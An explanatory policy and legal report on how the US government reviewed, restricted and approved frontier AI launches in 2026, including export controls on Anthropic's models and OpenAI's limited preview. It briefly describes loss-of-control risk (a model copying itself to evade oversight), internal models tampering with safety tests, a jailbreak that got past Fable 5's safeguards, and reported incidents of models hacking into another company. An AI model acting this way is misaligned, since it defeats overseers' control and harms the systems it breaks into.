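# Government approval of AI model launches: the missing legal framework and the difficulty of judging frontier safety

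## What does it mean for a government to approve an AI model launch?

Government approval of an AI model launch is a public authority's decision on whether a company may release a new model to people outside the company. If the law forbids release until the authority consents, the arrangement is an approval regime, also known as licensing or preclearance. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adds the condition that the regulator must base its consent on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. New medicines and new types of aircraft reach the US market this way.

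On paper, AI models do not need US government approval to launch. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet the government influenced several launches that summer. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the result is licensing in practice. Whether it is right depends partly on what a licensing system is and which steps in a model's life such a system would have to control.

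### Frontier models, their risks and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the most advanced of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

Reviewers are mainly concerned with three dangers. A model that is good at finding unknown software flaws could help attackers break into hospitals, banks or government networks. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry could help an untrained person make or obtain a pathogen or a poison. The third danger is loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and evades their oversight, for instance by copying itself to outside computers. The June order's threshold covers only cyber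 capabilities.

Four public bodies recur in this field:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
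- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has a narrower job under the June order. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models that developers share with it before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that Washington had asked US developers to stop this sharing, then withdrew the request.
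- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports from developers on their most capable models.

### The stages of a model's life

A model is produced by a training run, in which many specialised chips adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished weights are a computer file. Salvador points out that anyone who obtains this file is in much the same position as the company that paid for the training.

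Leading US developers have traditionally kept their weights private. As Vagle (2026) describes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, the company usually runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, and users run the model themselves.

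| Stage | Who can use the model | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody outside the development team | Require notice, a risk assessment or permission to begin |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems inside the company | Require risk reports and security measures, or send inspectors |
| Limited preview | Partners whom the company selects | Test the model and help to choose the partners |
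| Public access through the company's servers | Customers, under the company's filters and monitoring | Approve, delay or attach conditions; order withdrawal later |
| Release of open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approve or refuse beforehand; very little afterwards |

Many models skip a stage, and most of the leading US models never reach the last one. The stages also give a reviewer options besides approving or rejecting a model outright. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the form of release as part of the safety decision, since a model too risky for unrestricted use may be acceptable with gated access.

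Public launch is the most visible of these moments, but for some risks it comes too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) shows how long developers can use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners and had no plans for general release. A rule that applied only at public launch would not have covered Mythos Preview in April, although that model prompted the June order.

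Several kinds of harm can occur in those weeks. An employee could misuse the model or steal its weights. The model could interfere with safety tests or corrupt the training of its successor. Companies also run "helpful-only" versions internally, which lack the refusals and filters that protect the public product. Theft by outside hackers is a weaker reason to single out this period, since stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, according to Delaney and colleagues. But a government that decides only at launch cannot undo a theft that has already happened.

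Most AI rules take effect at market entry. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to product law, which assumes that products are developed before they are used and that the danger lies in customers using them. AI developers break this pattern when they use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Whether a law covers that use may depend on what it means by "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) examined legal uses of the word and found that in most cases it could cover more than public or commercial release.

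If officials decide before training, they have no model to test and must rely on a forecast of what it will be able to do. If they wait until internal deployment has begun, they can test the model itself, but some of the exposure has already happened. Because a single approval cannot avoid both problems, Salvador proposes one before training and another before release.

The last stage, publishing the weights, presents the opposite difficulty. A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so any review has to happen before then. According to Tech Policy Press, the voluntary US review apparently excludes open-weight models.

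### Disclosure, notification, approval and recall

Public debate often runs together four kinds of oversight that leave the company with very different amounts of freedom.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information or give it to officials, but the developer may launch the model regardless of what the information shows. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. Developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, but neither law sets a minimum for what the plan must achieve. Developers must also report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for independent verification in either statute. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*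 (2026) proposes fuller reports on internal models, covering their capabilities, uses and safeguards, as well as the company's governance.

Notification means that the developer tells the authority before it takes a step, so that officials can investigate or prepare for the consequences. The June order combines voluntary notification with access. A developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, but the developer still decides whether to launch it.

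Approval reverses the default, so a launch cannot happen until the authority consents. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this requirement to starting training, releasing weights and opening API access. A notification requirement can gradually become an approval requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first announce large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and eventually might need the regulator's permission to begin.

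Powers to restrict or recall a model apply after release. They let useful products out quickly and let governments respond to harms that nobody foresaw. They work reasonably well while the model stays on the company's servers. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. These powers achieve little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

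A strong power of recall can also change how companies respond to voluntary requests. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress sees an implicit threat behind that request. This is an inference from the order of events, but a reasonable one, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products will take a request from the same government more seriously than it would have a month before.

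### The seven parts of an approval regime

A working approval regime needs a trigger, a standard, evidence, a decision-maker, a deadline, an appeals process and duties after approval. To see what each is for, suppose a company named Larkfield has trained a model, Osprey, and wants to launch it publicly on 1 June.

Larkfield must first know whether Osprey is covered, which depends on the trigger for the approval process. In Salvador's scheme, any model whose planned training computation exceeds a set amount enters the process before training starts. Officials can check that amount in advance, but the rule may also cover harmless models. The June order relies on measured ability, with a classified threshold, and the government has not published the framework for carrying it out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, therefore lists which models are covered as a question still open. Without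 a clear trigger, Larkfield may decide that Osprey is only an update to last year's model and file nothing. Existing laws already leave room for such decisions, because SB 53 and RAISE attach duties to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word.

Suppose Osprey is covered, and tests show that it finds serious flaws in common software. Attackers and the people who repair the software would both want it. Without a safety standard, meaning a stated level of risk or protection that the model must meet, one official may refuse approval and another may grant it, both in good faith, and Larkfield cannot know what Osprey must achieve to be approved. Officials can also impose conditions unrelated to safety; the Center for American Progress fears secret demands about what a model may say. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator lists requirements during training, and the company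 plans an experiment to meet each one. Salvador considers writing that list one of the main obstacles to the scheme.

Larkfield then submits a twelve-page summary of its own tests, with good scores and no raw data. If the regime does not specify what evidence developers must submit, officials have to take the summary on trust. They cannot tell how hard the testers tried to bring out Osprey's dangerous abilities, or whether customers will get the version the testers examined. A regime could require the full results, direct access to the model, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence.

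In May a Commerce Department official tells Larkfield that Osprey looks fine. A week later an intelligence official asks the company to wait. Nobody has said which of them decides. The June order lets the NSA director designate a model, but that is different from permitting its launch. The order creates no licence, so it names no one to grant permission. Mark and Scher conclude that a real licensing power in the United States would need a new act of Congress. Who decides also matters for fairness. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other, or who holds back a model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. Secrecy would make either action hard to detect.

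The first of June passes without an answer. Larkfield's customers move to a competitor, and officials have no particular reason to hurry. A deadline fixes this only if the law also specifies what happens when officials don't answer in time. Under the US drug law of 1938, for example, a new medicine could be sold unless officials blocked it within 60 days. The June order sets a 30-day period of access but doesn't provide for a decision at the end of it. A very short deadline would also cause trouble, because officials who ran out of time would have to approve or refuse the model before they had finished examining it. Mark and Scher see the pace of administrative procedure as one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation, because models change faster than agencies usually act.

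Officials finally refuse to approve Osprey, saying it gave dangerous advice about chemicals. Larkfield's engineers believe the graders penalised facts found in any university textbook. Without an appeal process, the company cannot see the reasoning or correct any mistake, and an outside group could not challenge an approval it thought too lenient. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Mark and Scher consider the due process problems of approval regulation small, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

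Suppose instead that Osprey wins approval on 20 June. In August a user discovers a prompt that gets past its refusals. In September Larkfield retrains it and connects it to new tools, so the product on sale is no longer the one that officials examined. Duties that continue after approval are meant for such events. Salvador would attach conditions of use to each approval and require continuing safety and security measures. Under SB 53, developers already have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, and only 24 hours if it could soon kill or badly injure someone. An approval must also state which form of release it covers. If officials assessed Osprey with Larkfield's filters in place and the company then publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards by further training, and Larkfield's duties will not cover their copies.

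## How did the US government come to decide on model launches in 2026?

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump rescinded an order of President Biden's that had required AI companies to share safety test results with officials. Some testing continued by agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release, though not every frontier company had such an agreement. Seventeen months after Trump rescinded the order, officials were reviewing OpenAI's list of early customers for its newest model.

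The executive order and the companies' statements are public, and reporters have seen the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic. But outsiders know the contents of the August framework only from unnamed people who attended briefings on it.

### From Mythos Preview to a postponed order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government soon began working on a policy in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, posted on 30 June 2026, describes ten weeks of work on the policy with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, which puts the start in late April.

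Trump planned to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). Earlier drafts included a request that developers provide 90 days of early access to their models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June reduced this to at most 30 days.

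David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, may have contributed to the reversal. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that White House staff had believed Sacks supported the order and that he blindsided them. This report is weak evidence of what happened there. But Sacks did write publicly around that time that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

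Most of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review process with other agencies.

Clause (a) requires the classified tests that the threshold for covered frontier models is based on. The NSA director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a model. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how close its model came to the threshold.

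Under the voluntary framework set out in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered and can give the government access to a covered model. They can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Press reports have often got the timing of that access wrong. The White House text sets a period of up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The Associated Press and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, placed the window before public release. The difference would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received. Under the order's wording, the government's access could have started around 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic's announcement, whereas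 the press version would have given no start date because there was no public launch.

Clause (c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, covers only "this section". It limits what officials can do under section 3 but doesn't reduce their powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used some of that authority against Anthropic.

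### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

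According to two accounts from Anthropic's side, officials had known about the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company went further, telling Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the deployment.

The same Axios article describes what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to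 take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop exporting the models to any destination and to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. In the letter, which Freifeld saw, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the department privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence.

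The directive as written did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. It also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. The argument is plausible because officials had asked Anthropic earlier that day to pull the model altogether.

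The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic reran the exercise on weaker models, several found the same flaws. It tried the exploit on eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

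A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different explanation, saying that Anthropic had treated the report as an isolated finding and that the order "would have never happened" if the company had taken the matter seriously and paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments.

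CAISI's reported view makes Kessler's account harder to assess. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler and the researchers could both be right if officials thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk on a model this capable. In that case, the dispute was about how much risk is acceptable, which no rule had settled.

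Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

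Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers. Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No US law requires the Commerce Department to approve AI models for domestic sale.

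### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a launch in advance. The administration reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before foreign governments and criminals could use the model.

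OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 series, with Sol as the most capable of three versions. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like notification. Press reports describe something closer to approval. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relayed a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also reported that customers needed government clearance, although OpenAI described the process to them as sending names and receiving feedback.

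OpenAI's own tests put Sol below the "critical" cyber level in the company's safety policy. The model found bugs in the code behind Chrome and Firefox, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but objected to making it "the long-term default", because the delay kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

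The wait lasted 13 days. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had cleared a broad launch after CAISI ran tests and OpenAI met with officials. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House met its August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish the result. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework, which observers had expected to see. An official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

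On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People briefed on the meetings described it to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article of that day, gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
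- Open-weight models are outside it.
- During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

If this account is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, while the framework's "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so testers would examine something near the finished product, but only after the company's own staff and perhaps its partners had been using it.

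The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The timing was bad for the administration because OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic had then acknowledged three similar incidents involving its own models.

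In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the review. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI. It also sought a preliminary injunction. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In mid-October, Conner still described the framework as unreleased.

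### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned to industry self-policing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its subjects include independent audits and protection against models gaining access to systems they should not enter. The accord contained four commitments without dates. Trump has called it "morally binding", which left open the question of enforcement that *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) had raised before the accord's release.

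Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows his instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

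The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the same meeting it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports.

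The accord got its dates in December. After a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published these deadlines on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
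| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for the same controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no date by which auditors must finish their work. A company could meet every deadline on the list and still launch a model without waiting for the auditors' findings.

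### Does "de facto licensing" describe the US system?

Within a day of the Fable shutdown, a person familiar with the events told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not now defy the White House. Judged against the seven parts of an approval regime, the American arrangement has considerable power but very little procedure.

| Part | The June order and the reported framework | What happened in June and July |
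|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified cyber threshold, and undefined terms in the framework | An official named Mythos-level ability as the bar |
| Standard | None published | None stated. Anthropic blocked the reported jailbreak |
| Evidence | Government access to the model | Company tests, CAISI tests and a report from Amazon |
| Decision-maker | The NSA director designates models, and nobody approves them | The commerce secretary for Anthropic, two White House offices for OpenAI |
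| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no decision due at the end | None. Controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, the GPT-5.6 preview 13 |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | The companies negotiated |
| Later duties | None in the order | Anthropic promised to share jailbreak findings and new safeguards |

The administration can fairly object to the label "government approval". Its order rules out licensing under section 3. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, and no law stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The government imposed the controls on Anthropic after a launch, in response to a specific report about one model, and lifted them once the company had changed its safeguards. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

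Other official statements undercut this defence. The day after the shutdown, Axios quoted an administration official as saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. This public warning from the official in charge of export controls makes that path considerably less voluntary. It also supports the Center for American Progress's reading of the request to OpenAI.

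Critics who describe the government's approach as "licensing" disagree about what is wrong with it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. Transformer objected that officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, against a company they were already fighting. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe launches, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". In the House committee, Democrats complained that policy was being made by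 private letter, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement.

Ball's description fits the evidence best. In June and July the government held an informal veto over two companies' most capable models, backed by its power to pull a product after launch. This was more than voluntary cooperation but less than an approval regime, because no law made release depend on the government's consent. It is harder to judge whether the veto has lasted beyond the summer, since both cases came before the framework and the government does not publish the names of companies that submit models under it.

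The missing standard is probably the most serious gap for other developers. Anthropic regained its market by blocking one technique and promising closer cooperation, and OpenAI waited 13 days for a model that it had rated below its highest danger level in its own tests. A third company could study both cases and still not know what its next model would have to withstand.

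## Which existing laws let the US government stop a launch, and where do they fall short?

Congress has never required federal approval to launch an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't change that. The order invokes no statute, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without one. Officials who want to stop a launch must therefore use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and there are five main candidates.

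| Power | What officials must show | What they can order | Main weakness against a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | For the June notice, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in named countries | A licence before any export or any release to foreign nationals | Remote use may not be an export, and American users fall outside the rules |
| Defense Production Act | A need of the national defence | Priority for government contracts; reports from companies | It secures supplies and does not restrict them |
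| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | A ban on transactions involving foreign interests | Congress exempted "informational materials" |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deception, or substantial injury to consumers | An end to the practice | A company can describe a dangerous model honestly |
| Procurement designations | A supply-chain risk to government systems | Exclusion from government contracts | Everyone else can still buy the product |

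### Export controls

The commerce secretary's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's stated purposes include controlling weapons proliferation, terrorism and the disruption of critical infrastructure, which fits the fear that a model will help hackers. The Act also lets the secretary take any other action needed to carry it out, unless another law prohibits that action. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read that clause broadly in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

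The Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly every item in the United States and every American item abroad, but an item can fall under the rules without needing a licence. When an item does need one, it is usually because it is on a list of controlled goods and technologies. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of advanced models on that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

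Without a listing, Lutnick relied on an "is informed" notice against Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security may send one when there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the bureau has sent these notices fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

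The rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country. The government could best defend this wider scope by citing the word "diversion". Officials could argue that a narrower control would fail because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Paris. But that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service.

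Lutnick also cited section 4817 of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked him whether the department had first completed the interagency and public notice process set out in that section. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard.

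#### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

How this applies to AI depends on what the foreign person receives. For example, three people might use Osprey, a model from the imaginary developer Larkfield: a Canadian engineer at Larkfield's Seattle office, a customer in Berlin and an Indian student in Chicago.

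The government's case is strongest for the engineer, who works directly with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", so giving them to a foreign employee is probably a deemed export. He also points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

When the Berlin customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, the weights stay on Larkfield's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of foreign access to American software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to remote use of controlled technology, and Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law falls short. A court might give the vote little weight. The textile company in *Changji* made a similar argument from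 a pending bill, and the judges replied that the bill might merely settle a dispute about existing law.

The case of the student in Chicago depends on whether Larkfield has "released" anything. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. The student sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. If the essay is right, the department had no authority over the students, workers and visitors inside the country whom its June order covered.

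The government could answer that access gives away the technology indirectly, through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. Engineers can do this, though it is laborious, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make a chat with Osprey one.

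Officials could also try to control particular answers from a model. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's instructions for building such an item. But it would justify blocking only those answers. To ban the model entirely, officials would have to show that the company's filters don't work. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and no category of answers.

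Some export lawyers read the law more broadly. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials may reasonably stop an export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This is a good argument for controlling weights, but for remote use the critics' reading fits the text of the rules better, especially when the user is in the United States.

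#### Published models and American users

The regulations generally exclude published software and information, which matters most for open-weight models. Some published material can still be covered, such as electronic source code for encryption. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion because its product was so widely available. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic sold access to Fable but did not publish its code or weights.

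R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers. That objection holds for downloaded weights, but the government can control a model on a company's servers through the company, as the Fable shutdown showed.

The bigger gap is that export law gives the department no power over an American citizen using an American model in the United States, even a criminal hacker. Unlike Anthropic, a company with a reliable nationality check could receive the same letter and still launch to most of its domestic market that day.

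#### How far can courts review an export order?

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges strike down decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. The export statute removes this review, with two narrow exceptions. Outside those exceptions, a company can bring only an "ultra vires" claim, which requires showing that officials plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The D.C. Circuit has described such claims as long shots, comparing them to a "Hail Mary pass".

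*Changji* shows how hard this test is to meet. In 2020 the department cut off American exports to a Chinese spinning company over forced labour. The company argued that the section on listing foreign firms did not mention human rights. The court held that the section did not forbid listing a firm on those grounds, and that the clause on other necessary actions allowed it. The judges also doubted that they could enforce the department's own regulations in this kind of challenge.

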